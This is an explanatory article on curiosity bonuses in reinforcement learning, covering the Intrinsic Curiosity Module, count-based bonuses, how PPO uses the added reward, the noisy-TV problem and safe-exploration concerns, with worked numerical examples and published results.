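# Curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning: the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and the risk of reckless exploration

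## What is a curiosity bonus, and why would an agent need one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself and adds to the reward for its task, usually when it reaches situations that it has rarely met or that it predicts badly. Researchers use these bonuses when the task reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it. The best-known way to compute one is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2017. The safety concern about curious agents arises because the ICM bonus measures surprise but has no term for harm.

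### A robot in a maze

A robot in a maze has a single goal, which is to reach a charging dock. The robot's control program is the *agent* and the maze is its *environment*. The environment's *state* at each step consists of where the robot stands, which way it faces and which doors are open. The agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, which may show only part of that state, and picks an *action*, such as moving forward or turning left. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines a *policy* as a rule for choosing actions from past actions and observations. An *episode* is one attempt at the maze, ending when the robot reaches the dock or runs out of time. Much of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the full state and the chance of each next state depends only on the current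 state and the action.

The environment pays 1 at the dock and 0 everywhere else. This is the *extrinsic reward*. The agent's training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, and most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a robot that docks at step 100 earns a return of about 0.37, and one that docks at step 350 earns about 0.03. Training shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns, so a robot that has found two routes to the dock will learn to favour the shorter one.

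### Why chance does not find the goal

All of this assumes that the robot has found the dock at least once. Until then, every return is zero, so training has no basis for preferring one action over another. Researchers call this kind of reward *sparse*.

Random movement is a slow way to reach the first success. Suppose the maze is a straight corridor, the robot starts at the closed end, and the dock is 270 cells away. If the robot steps forward or back with equal probability, it will need 270², or 72,900, steps on average to reach the dock, while an optimal policy needs 270.

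*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the ICM, tested agents in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The map had nine rooms connected by corridors. The agent could move forward, left or right or do nothing, and it earned +1 for finding a vest at a fixed spot and zero otherwise. An episode stopped after 2,100 steps. An optimal policy needed 270 steps to reach the vest in the "sparse" setting and 350 in the "very sparse" setting.

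Their baseline was A3C, a standard policy-training algorithm of the time, with a simple exploration rule that occasionally replaces the agent's preferred action with a random one. It failed in both settings. With ICM's bonus, the same algorithm reached a perfect score in the 270-step setting and in 66% of runs in the 350-step one. Each method had only three runs, so 66% means two of them. An agent can sometimes manage without a bonus, though. The paper reports that another algorithm, TRPO, had a mean score of 26% in the 270-step setting without one, but its median was zero. Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent with random numbers instead of the curiosity signal, and none of those agents reached the vest. To help exploration, extra reward has to depend on where the agent has been or what it has learned.

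A designer could try to avoid the problem by paying the robot for getting closer to the dock. In a maze that can lead it into the nearest dead end and keep it there, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write down what "closer" means. A curiosity bonus asks for no such knowledge of the task. The usual recipe, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it out, is a weighted sum:

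total reward = extrinsic reward + η × curiosity bonus

The coefficient η is the curiosity strength, and a designer may let it decay during training. The same paper points out that the sum changes the reward function, and with it the problem the agent is solving. The best policy for the sum may therefore not be the best policy for the task. For example, a bonus of 1 at every step with η = 0.01 adds 2 points over 200 steps (ignoring the discount), twice the dock's reward.

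### Paying for rarely visited states

One family of bonuses counts. The agent keeps a tally n of its visits to each state, and the bonus falls as n grows. The two obvious formulas, 1/n and 1/√n, behave quite differently:

| Visits to the state (n) | Bonus 1/n | Bonus 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Over 10,000 visits to one cell of the maze, the first formula pays out about 9.8 in total and the second about 198.5.

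The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n. This keeps the bonus in proportion to what the agent still does not know about a state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to its estimate of each action's value and has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of optimal behaviour. The paper also cites Kolter and Ng's proof that an algorithm whose bonus stays below a constant times 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour in this sense, because it stops exploring too soon. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in worlds small enough to list every state in a table, the 1/√n bonus gives close to the best available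 balance between exploring and collecting reward, even where outcomes are highly random.

A robot with a camera does not live in such a world. Two images of the same corridor almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every count is zero or one and every state looks new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a model that gives each image a probability, and compared the probability ρ of an image before the model learned from it with the probability ρ′ just afterwards:

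pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 2/100 to 3/101, the formula gives 2, the same as a plain count. An image that looks familiar barely changes the model, so it gets a high pseudo-count even if that exact image has never occurred before. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps, but an agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

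### Paying for surprise

The other family of bonuses, which includes ICM, rewards the agent for prediction errors. The agent trains a *forward model*, a network that predicts its next observation from its present observation and action, and the size of the error becomes the bonus. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) finds both ideas in the work of the psychologist Berlyne, who separated novelty, which depends on how often and how recently someone has met a thing, from surprisingness, which depends on what they expected. A familiar object can still be surprising if it appears in an unexpected place.

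The idea of rewarding a learning program for its prediction errors goes back to Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. The controller received a reward whenever its model's prediction was wrong, so it would learn to bring about situations that the model predicted badly. As the model trained on those situations and improved, the reward there would disappear and the controller would move on. Schmidhuber called that last stage boredom. Any reinforcement learning algorithm could pursue the new reward just as it pursued the original one, so no separate mechanism was needed.

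The scheme depends on errors going away with practice, but some never do. For example, the maze might contain a closed door and a machine that tosses a fair coin whenever the robot presses a button. The robot doesn't know whether there is a corridor behind the door, but it can find out by opening it once. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more experience removes. The coin toss involves *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from real randomness, so the next toss is as uncertain after a million tosses as it was before the first.

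We can score the predictions as numbers, with 1 for heads or a corridor and 0 for tails or a wall. A model with no information predicts 0.5 in both cases and is off by 0.5. The error soon falls to nearly zero at the door, but 0.5 remains the best prediction at the coin machine, so the error there is 0.5 on every toss. A robot whose reward is the error can collect 500 points from a thousand button presses, but only about one point from the door. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

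*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), a second paper from the same year, addressed this difficulty by defining curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and proposing to reward the improvement instead of the error. The robot then gets almost no reward over time from the coin machine, because its model never gets better at predicting the coin, but it is still rewarded at the door as long as there is something to learn. Schmidhuber tested the idea with an agent in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent had learned to spend its time where the model could still improve. The world was very small and random search is a weak baseline, but the result fits the argument.

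Rewarding learning progress also fits human curiosity better than rewarding raw error. Sun and colleagues report Berlyne's hypothesis that a stimulus becomes more attractive as its intensity rises, up to a point, and then less attractive, so that people lose interest in what is too simple or too much to take in. A bonus for raw error keeps growing with the error. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrated the alternative with an example in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for its own learning progress needs only the policy of opening the next red box.

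Yet ICM, which became the best-known method, rewards prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, class it as an instance of Schmidhuber's first formula, with the error measured in learned features of the image rather than the image itself. Pathak and colleagues knew of the second formula but set it aside, saying that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Rewarding learning progress also faces a theoretical objection. Bellemare and colleagues proved, for a broad class of models, that the information an agent gains from seeing a state is at most one divided by the state's pseudo-count. In small worlds, where pseudo-counts match real counts, Kolter and Ng's negative result therefore applies to a bonus proportional to that gain, and the agent explores too little.

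Randomness can also mislead an agent whose bonus is based on counts. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose between an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and a display that keeps showing random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing by watching. The researchers gave the agent a count bonus of 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times it has already seen an observation. Over any span of 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the largest possible bonus skips the inspection and watches the display. A bonus for surprising observations has the same effect. The example shows that a bonus can reward an agent for learning less, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built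 the environment to make this point and worked out the best policies mathematically, without training any agents.

### Exploration that can do damage

A robot that drives into a wall in a simulator wastes only the time spent on that episode, but a real one may break itself or whatever it hits.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper defines it as ensuring that an agent's exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This definition allows some harm if the value of exploring is greater. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

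Amodei and colleagues complained that common exploration methods "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". One example is epsilon-greedy, the rule that A3C used in the VizDoom test, which sometimes acts at random. Another is R-max, which treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were sure to be good. They thought it should often be possible to do better with very little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. They also warned that more sophisticated methods, which follow a coherent exploration plan over a long time, could do more harm than random actions. A plan to explore a staircase, for example, would take a robot onto the stairs, where random movements might not.

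The warning seems to apply to curiosity bonuses too, although they were not on the list, because a bonus is meant to replace dithering with sustained travel towards unfamiliar states. Schmidhuber conceded in 2010 that "curiosity can indeed kill the cat", though he meant only that in some environments a curious agent performs worse at its task.

Suppose the maze has an open stairwell. When the robot first reaches the edge, its visit count there is one, and its forward model has not been trained on any falls. Both kinds of bonus are large at that spot, and neither formula includes a term for damage. But a fall may end the episode and prevent the robot from collecting more bonuses, so the formulas alone do not determine how a trained agent will behave.

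## How does the Intrinsic Curiosity Module add reward to PPO?

At every step, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes one number from the agent's observation before acting, its action and its observation afterwards. The training program adds that number to the extrinsic reward, and a policy-training algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) learns from the sum. In the simplest version, PPO receives only the total, so a point for surprise counts as much as a point for the task.

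### From two observations to one number

Pathak and colleagues built ICM from three neural networks. The *encoder*, written φ, turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers called features. In the VizDoom experiments, each observation was a stack of four greyscale images of 42 × 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, which the encoder reduced to 288. If s is the observation before an action and s′ is the one after it, their features are φ(s) and φ(s′).

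The *inverse model* receives φ(s) and φ(s′) and predicts which action the agent took between them. The agent had four actions in VizDoom, so the network outputs four probabilities. Its loss, L_I, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the action the agent took. A network that has learned nothing gives each action a probability of 1/4 and has a loss of about 1.39. If it gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

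The *forward model* receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts the features that will follow. With φ̂(s′) for the prediction, its loss is:

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars with the square mean that we take the difference in each feature, square it and add up the results. The curiosity bonus is the same quantity multiplied by the curiosity strength η:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Suppose the encoder has only two features and the robot in the maze opens a door for the first time. The true features of the next image are (1, 0), but the forward model predicted (0.4, 0.8). The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, their squares add up to 1.0, and the bonus is 0.5η. After the robot opens the door several more times and the forward model trains on the results, its prediction improves to (0.9, 0.1). The squared error falls to 0.02 and the bonus to 0.01η, one fiftieth of the first bonus.

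Pathak and colleagues wrote the training of the policy and of the three networks as a single objective:

minimise −λ × (expected sum of rewards) + (1 − β) × L_I + β × L_F

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" sets β to 0.2, which gives the inverse loss four times the weight of the forward loss. It sets λ, the weight of the policy term relative to these two losses, to 0.1. The policy is rewarded for the forward model's prediction errors, while the forward model is trained to reduce them, as in Schmidhuber's first scheme.

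Implementations prevent training from raising the reward by making the forward model worse, which the formula alone would allow. In the version of ICM in Ray, an open-source machine learning library, the three networks have their own optimiser, and the policy receives the bonus as a plain number. The policy can therefore increase the bonus only by choosing different actions, not by altering the forward model.

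### Why predict the action?

A simpler design would drop the inverse model and predict the next image pixel by pixel. Pathak and colleagues explain the problem with this design using the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so looking at a tree keeps earning reward, just as the coin machine did. They divide everything that can change an observation into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things that it cannot control and that do not affect it, like the leaves. The features should cover the first two groups and leave out the third.

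Predicting the agent's action is meant to train the encoder to record what helps identify the action and ignore the rest. When the agent turns left in front of a tree, the trunk shifts to the right in the image and the leaves move about. Because only the trunk's shift reveals the action, the encoder can lower the action-prediction loss L_I by recording that shift in its 288 features, but not by recording the positions of the leaves.

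The forward loss can also help the encoder ignore the leaves. In Ray's code it trains the encoder too, and a feature that followed the leaves would be hard to predict and would raise L_F. But with the forward loss alone, the encoder could give the same output for every image, which would make prediction perfect and the bonus zero everywhere. The inverse loss prevents this, because constant features contain no information about the action.

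The inverse loss favours features that reveal the agent's own action, but a vehicle driven by someone else reveals no more about that action than the leaves do. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include such vehicles, but no term in the objective ensures this. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that shares three authors with the ICM paper, acknowledges that features learned this way may leave out important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. If a moving hazard is one of those parts, its surprising movements would add little to the bonus.

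Pathak and colleagues tested what the inverse model contributes by removing it and rewarding the agent for errors in predicted pixels. When the vest in VizDoom was 270 steps away, this version learned about as quickly as ICM. At 350 steps it never succeeded. It also did worse than ICM when episodes began in any of 17 places around the map, perhaps because the walls had different textures and the network had to learn to predict them all. ICM also did better in a separate test with white noise on part of the screen.

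In a follow-up study, Burda and colleagues gave the encoder random weights, froze it and trained the forward model to predict its output. Among agents that learned from curiosity alone, features learned by predicting the action beat random ones in only 55% of 48 Atari games, while raw pixels did badly everywhere. The researchers suggest that Atari screens are simple enough for random features to keep most of what matters. Frozen features also give the forward model a fixed target, whereas learned features change during training. However, learned features transferred better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* There is therefore good evidence for predicting features instead of pixels, but weaker evidence that the features must be learned by predicting the action.

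### What PPO does with a reward

Pathak and colleagues trained their policies in the ICM paper with A3C, not PPO, but noted that the bonus could work with a range of other algorithms. PPO appeared in the same year, and Burda and colleagues used it in the 2018 follow-up because they had found it robust and it needed little tuning. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls PPO one of the most popular algorithms that learn from data the current policy has just collected.

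PPO alternates between acting and learning. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program then estimates an *advantage* for each action, which measures how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a *value function* V, a network that estimates the return from a given state. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

advantage = reward + γV(s′) − V(s)

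Training should make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO makes several passes over each batch of data to learn more from it. With older methods, this is risky because repeated passes can change the policy so much that the data no longer reflect how it behaves.

The solution proposed by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, was to compare the new policy with the one that collected the data. For each action, the *ratio* is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average of this expression:

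min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25 and the advantage is positive, the expression grows as the new probability rises, but stops growing at 0.30. If the advantage is negative, the expression grows as the probability falls, but stops growing at 0.20.

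Taking the minimum lets training correct mistakes. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1, but other changes to the network have made it more likely, raising its ratio to 1.5. The two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so training can push the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 matched the best result on each task. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. With no limit on the change in policy, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained agent did far worse than a random one.

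This clip acts on the policy and leaves the curiosity bonus unchanged. Whether the bonus is 0.01 or 100, the objective for a favoured action stops increasing at the same probability. But the limit applies anew at each update, so an action whose probability starts at 0.25 and grows by 20% per update reaches about 0.90 after seven updates. PPO therefore slows the agent's move towards surprising states but doesn't affect whether it eventually reaches them.

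PPO also has its own optional exploration method, an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. The bonus works the same way in a familiar corridor as in a new one, so it makes the agent's movement more varied but gives the agent no reason to seek out unfamiliar places.

### Following one bonus into the policy

In the door example, suppose the curiosity strength is 0.02 at the time of the update, so the robot earns a bonus of 0.01 the first time it opens the door and 0.0002 for a later opening. The extrinsic reward is zero because the dock is elsewhere. Suppose also that the value function is 0.05 on both sides of the door and the discount factor is 0.99.

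| | No bonus | First opening | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity bonus | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Total reward | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Advantage | −0.0005 | 0.0095 | −0.0003 |

The first time the robot opens the door, the advantage is positive, so PPO makes the robot more likely to open it again. Once the forward model has learned to predict what is behind the door, the advantage is slightly negative, so PPO no longer makes opening it more likely. In a real run, the value function would also learn to predict the bonus, so the advantage would shrink even before the bonus did.

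PPO normally credits an action with rewards that arrive more than one step later. It adds up the one-step advantages that follow the action, multiplying each by a weight that shrinks with distance. With common settings (a discount factor of 0.99 and a second factor of 0.95), the weight falls by about 6% per step. A curiosity bonus ten steps after an action adds about 54% of its size to that action's advantage, and one fifty steps later adds about 5%. The value function carries the effect further back, because states that lead to bonuses gain value. This is how an agent learns to walk the length of a corridor to reach a reward at the end, and a bonus at the edge of a stairwell would reinforce walking towards the edge in the same way.

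Ray's code computes the bonuses for a batch, adds them to the rewards and then takes one training step on ICM's encoder and two models, using the same batch. The next visit to the same place therefore usually earns a smaller bonus. This means the reward changes while PPO is learning from it, which is one reason the details of the set-up matter so much.

### Keeping the two rewards in proportion

A prediction error of 1.0 might be enormous in one game and trivial in another, and errors shrink as training goes on, so it is hard to choose one curiosity strength that works everywhere. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) divides each bonus by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of bonuses varies. Its bonus is the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which differs from ICM's bonus but has the same scaling problem.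 The large-scale study scaled its rewards in a similar way. It also normalised the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalised the features when it combined the bonus with a task reward.

Normalising makes the bonus depend on an error's size relative to recent errors. If every error in the maze falls by half, the normalised bonus returns to its original size once the running estimate catches up. The agent still earns more in less familiar places, but growing familiarity with the whole maze no longer drives the bonus to zero.

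The program divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the bonus is its only reward, so doubling the curiosity strength η doubles both the advantages and their standard deviation, and the scaled advantages stay the same. Lowering η to make such an agent more cautious will therefore make little difference until the agent has found some extrinsic reward.

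Few researchers have studied choices of this kind systematically. *RLeXplore* (2024), which provides reference implementations of eight intrinsic rewards, reports that the details of implementing and optimising such rewards are underexplored and have no standard.

Another refinement gives the two rewards separate value functions. A return is a sum, so it splits into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part. The random network distillation paper trained a network with two outputs, or *value heads*, one for each part, and added them:

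V = V_E + V_I

This lets the designer use a different discount factor for each reward. Burda and colleagues tested several combinations on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Raising the extrinsic factor from 0.99 to 0.999 while keeping the intrinsic one at 0.99 greatly improved the agent's performance, but raising the intrinsic factor to 0.999 as well made it worse. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value with a factor of 0.999 and less than 1% with 0.99, so the better agent took distant game points into account but largely ignored distant intrinsic rewards.

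Separate heads also allow the two returns to end at different times. An *episodic* return stops when the episode does, and a *non-episodic* one continues into the next. Burda and colleagues made the extrinsic return episodic because an agent might otherwise learn to collect an easy reward near the start of the game, lose on purpose and repeat. They made the intrinsic return non-episodic, and their agents explored more rooms as a result. A non-episodic return also reduces how much an agent loses from an accident. If a fall down the stairwell ends the episode, a robot with an episodic return loses every bonus it could have earned afterwards. With a non-episodic return, it loses only the time it takes to get back.

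Adding a second value head did not improve performance by itself. When the intrinsic and extrinsic returns were both episodic and had the same discount factor, one head did slightly better than two, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

### The curiosity setting in Unity's toolkit

Unity's ML-Agents is a toolkit for training agents in environments made with the Unity game engine. *Solving sparse-reward tasks with Curiosity* (Juliani, 2018) announced that version 0.4 of the toolkit included ICM, which users could turn on alongside PPO, the default algorithm, with one line in a configuration file.

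Users of the current toolkit set a strength and a discount factor for each reward. Unity's *Training Configuration File* gives a typical range of 0.001 to 0.1 for curiosity strength, compared with 1.0 for the extrinsic reward. It advises choosing a curiosity strength at which neither reward overwhelms the other. The default is 1.0, so users who add curiosity without setting its strength get ten times the top of the typical range. An older manual page, Unity's *Reward Signals*, used 0.02 in a sample configuration.

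The strength setting strongly affects how soon the curiosity bonus can match the task reward. Suppose the bonus averages 0.5 points per step before scaling and finishing the task gives a reward of 2 points. Without discounting, the total bonus equals the task reward after 4 steps at a strength of 1.0, 40 steps at 0.1 and 4,000 steps at 0.001.

In older branches of the training code that Unity hosts on its Chinese site, the toolkit keeps a separate value estimate, discount factor and advantage for each reward, and averages the advantages before the policy update. Averaging scales the task and curiosity advantages equally, so the balance between them still depends on the strengths the user sets.

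The settings also include the size of ICM's networks, typically 64 to 256 units per layer. Unity advises keeping them small enough to force the encoder to compress the observation, but large enough for ICM to distinguish predicted observations from actual ones.

### What the bonus achieved in mazes

The VizDoom results of 2017 established ICM's reputation. Pathak and colleagues reported these scores for the setting in which the vest was 270 steps away:

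| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with ICM | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO with VIME | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| TRPO alone | 26.0% | 0% |
| A3C alone | 0% | 0% |

VIME is a rival bonus that rewards the agent for gaining information about how the environment works. Only the bonus differs between A3C with ICM and A3C without it, so that comparison isolates the bonus's effect. For VIME and TRPO, however, the ICM team used another group's figures, and TRPO is a different training algorithm that generally needs less experience than A3C but more computing time. The 54-point gap therefore reflects more than the choice of bonus. At 350 steps, ICM reached a perfect score in two out of three runs (66%).

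ICM also helped before the agent had a task to learn. An agent trained on the bonus alone learned to walk along corridors and often crossed the whole map, while an agent taking random actions tended to get stuck against walls. Pathak and colleagues then moved a curiosity-trained agent to a new map with new textures and added the reward for the vest. In the 350-step setting, it learned faster and scored higher than an agent trained from scratch on the new map with both rewards.

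These results come from small experiments with an algorithm that most users of ICM have since replaced. The 2018 study repeated the basic comparison with PPO in a custom nine-room Unity maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned +1 at the goal and zero elsewhere. PPO alone never found the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time, whether the features were random or learned by predicting actions. The result is therefore stronger evidence for rewarding prediction error in general than for ICM's encoder.

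Juliani found much the same in Pyramids, an environment that Unity designed to test the new feature. The agent has to find a switch in one of nine rooms, press it, then find a pyramid that appears elsewhere and knock a golden brick off the top. It gets a reward only for the brick. The agent senses its surroundings by measuring along lines that fan out in front of it, so this also tested ICM without camera images. Over five runs each, PPO alone often did no better than chance, while PPO with curiosity consistently solved the task. With curiosity alone, the agent travelled between rooms but did not learn to get the brick.

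Curiosity adds less where the agent can already find some reward. Juliani warned users not to expect much improvement in environments that give a reward after most actions. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also tried the bonus on five Atari games with sparse rewards, using an untuned strength of 0.01. They reported an improvement in four of them, but in the appendix they describe the difference as small and suggest that the balance between the bonus and the game's own reward needed tuning.

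## Why can a curious agent get stuck on random noise?

A curious agent can get stuck on random noise because training never reduces its prediction error on random events to zero. Over time, the source of the noise can come to give the largest curiosity bonus in the environment, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) filters out some kinds of noise but gives little protection against noise that the agent can trigger.

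### The part of the error that training cannot remove

Suppose the forward model predicts a number p, and the outcome y varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ². The expected squared error then has two parts:

expected (y − p)² = (μ − p)² + σ²

This follows from writing y − p as (y − μ) + (μ − p) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − p), averages to zero because y − μ does. The term (μ − p)² is the model's own error, which training can remove by moving p to μ. The average of (y − μ)² is the variance of the outcome, which training does not affect because it does not contain p.

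The coin machine in the robot's maze has a mean outcome of 0.5 if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. A badly trained model that predicts 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 on heads and 0.64 on tails. The average is 0.34, of which 0.09 comes from the model and 0.25 from the coin. Training moves the prediction to 0.5 and removes the 0.09. After that, the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1.

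Noise adds up when an observation has many random parts. Bhaskara and Wang built a 30 × 30 grid world in which every visit to the right half shows 200 new coin tosses. The expected squared errors add up to 50, so the prediction is off by a distance of about √50, or 7.07, however long the model trains. The model can learn the outcomes in the left half because they are predictable.

Whether a robot prefers noise to its task depends on how much reward each gives. Suppose the curiosity strength is 0.02, the discount factor is 0.99, and one of ICM's features records the coin. Each toss earns 0.02/2 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so tossing forever earns a discounted total of 0.25. The charging dock is worth about 0.37 from 100 steps away and 0.03 from 350. A robot that knew about both would therefore go to the dock if it were 100 steps away, but stay at the coin machine if it were 350 steps away. A screen of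 200 coins would give 0.5 per step, or 50 in total, enough to keep the robot there in both cases. Before the robot has found the dock, it can compare only bonuses, and the ones elsewhere in the maze are shrinking.

### How ICM keeps some noise out

Pathak and colleagues designed ICM's encoder to leave out whatever the agent's actions do not influence, and concluded that the agent would get "no rewards for reaching environmental states that are inherently unpredictable".

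They tested this in VizDoom, with the vest 270 steps away, by replacing a fixed 40% of the agent's image with white noise. In the text they report that ICM still achieved a perfect score, but in the graph's caption they write only that it succeeds "most of the times". The version that predicted pixels did much worse, even though it had solved the same task without the noise.

This is good evidence that ICM can ignore noise outside the agent's control, but the test was mild in one respect, because the noise filled the same part of the image wherever the agent went. Noise that is equally present everywhere can mask the difference between a familiar room and a new one, but it cannot draw the agent to a particular spot, as a television in one room can.

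### A television with a remote control

Suppose the robot has an extra action, pressing a button that switches a television to a random picture. Pressing the button and standing still differ only in what the screen shows. If the encoder ignores the screen, the inverse model cannot tell the two actions apart. If the robot uses them equally often, the model's best guess is a probability of 0.5 for each, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If the encoder's features differ from picture to picture, the model can infer from a new picture that the robot pressed the button, and the loss falls close to zero.

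Training therefore pushes the encoder to record something about the screen. Each observation contains the last four frames, so the encoder could in principle record only that the picture has just changed, which the forward model can predict from the action. But features that depend on which picture is showing also reveal the action, and the forward model cannot predict those features. They increase the forward loss, so that loss discourages them, but in the ICM paper's settings the forward loss has only a quarter of the inverse loss's weight.

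Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 in their nine-room Unity maze, where agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers added a television and an action to change the channel, learning slowed drastically, both with features learned by predicting actions and with random features. In long runs, the agents still sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. This may be because an agent that stumbles on the goal often enough learns that the goal gives more reward than the television.

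Later accounts have made the result sound more absolute. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent as learning to switch channels forever, which leaves out the runs that recovered. Burda and colleagues say they built the television because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games.

Noise that the agent controls can do more damage in other set-ups. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used MountainCar, a simple control task in which the state consists of a car's position and velocity, and divided the possible states into 100 bins. An agent using curiosity with features learned by predicting actions visited 90.92% of the bins on average over five runs. That share fell to 12.80% when the researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Freezing the car exaggerates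 the effect, because an agent watching noise cannot reach a new state at the same time.

### Two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*

The problem soon appeared in a game without an added television. In their paper on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues made Atari games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25, to prevent agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. They then compared RND, whose bonus does not involve predicting what happens next, with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's features.

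In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the second agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, one extra step determines whether the agent crosses into the next room, and the forward model cannot predict whether the game will add that step. Suppose the features of the two rooms are a distance D apart and the chance of crossing is 0.25. The best prediction lies a quarter of the way from the current room's features to the next room's, and the expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75 × D², or about 0.19D². D is large because the rooms look different, and the agent can return to the boundary repeatedly.

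The researchers reported these mean scores at the end of training:

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with forward-model bonus | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the forward-model bonus scored less than a sixth of what PPO scored without a bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. But a little randomness in the controls does not always make the bonus fail, since all six games repeated actions at random and the same bonus raised the score in *Venture* from 0 to 1,712.

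The two bonuses differed only in what the network had to predict, so the comparison isolates the effect of that choice well. The forward model predicted the features of a fixed random network, so the experiment did not test ICM itself. ICM's encoder would probably not have solved the problem, because the room the agent ends up in depends partly on how it moved, and learning to predict actions trains the encoder to keep information about their effects.

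### Testing ICM with PPO

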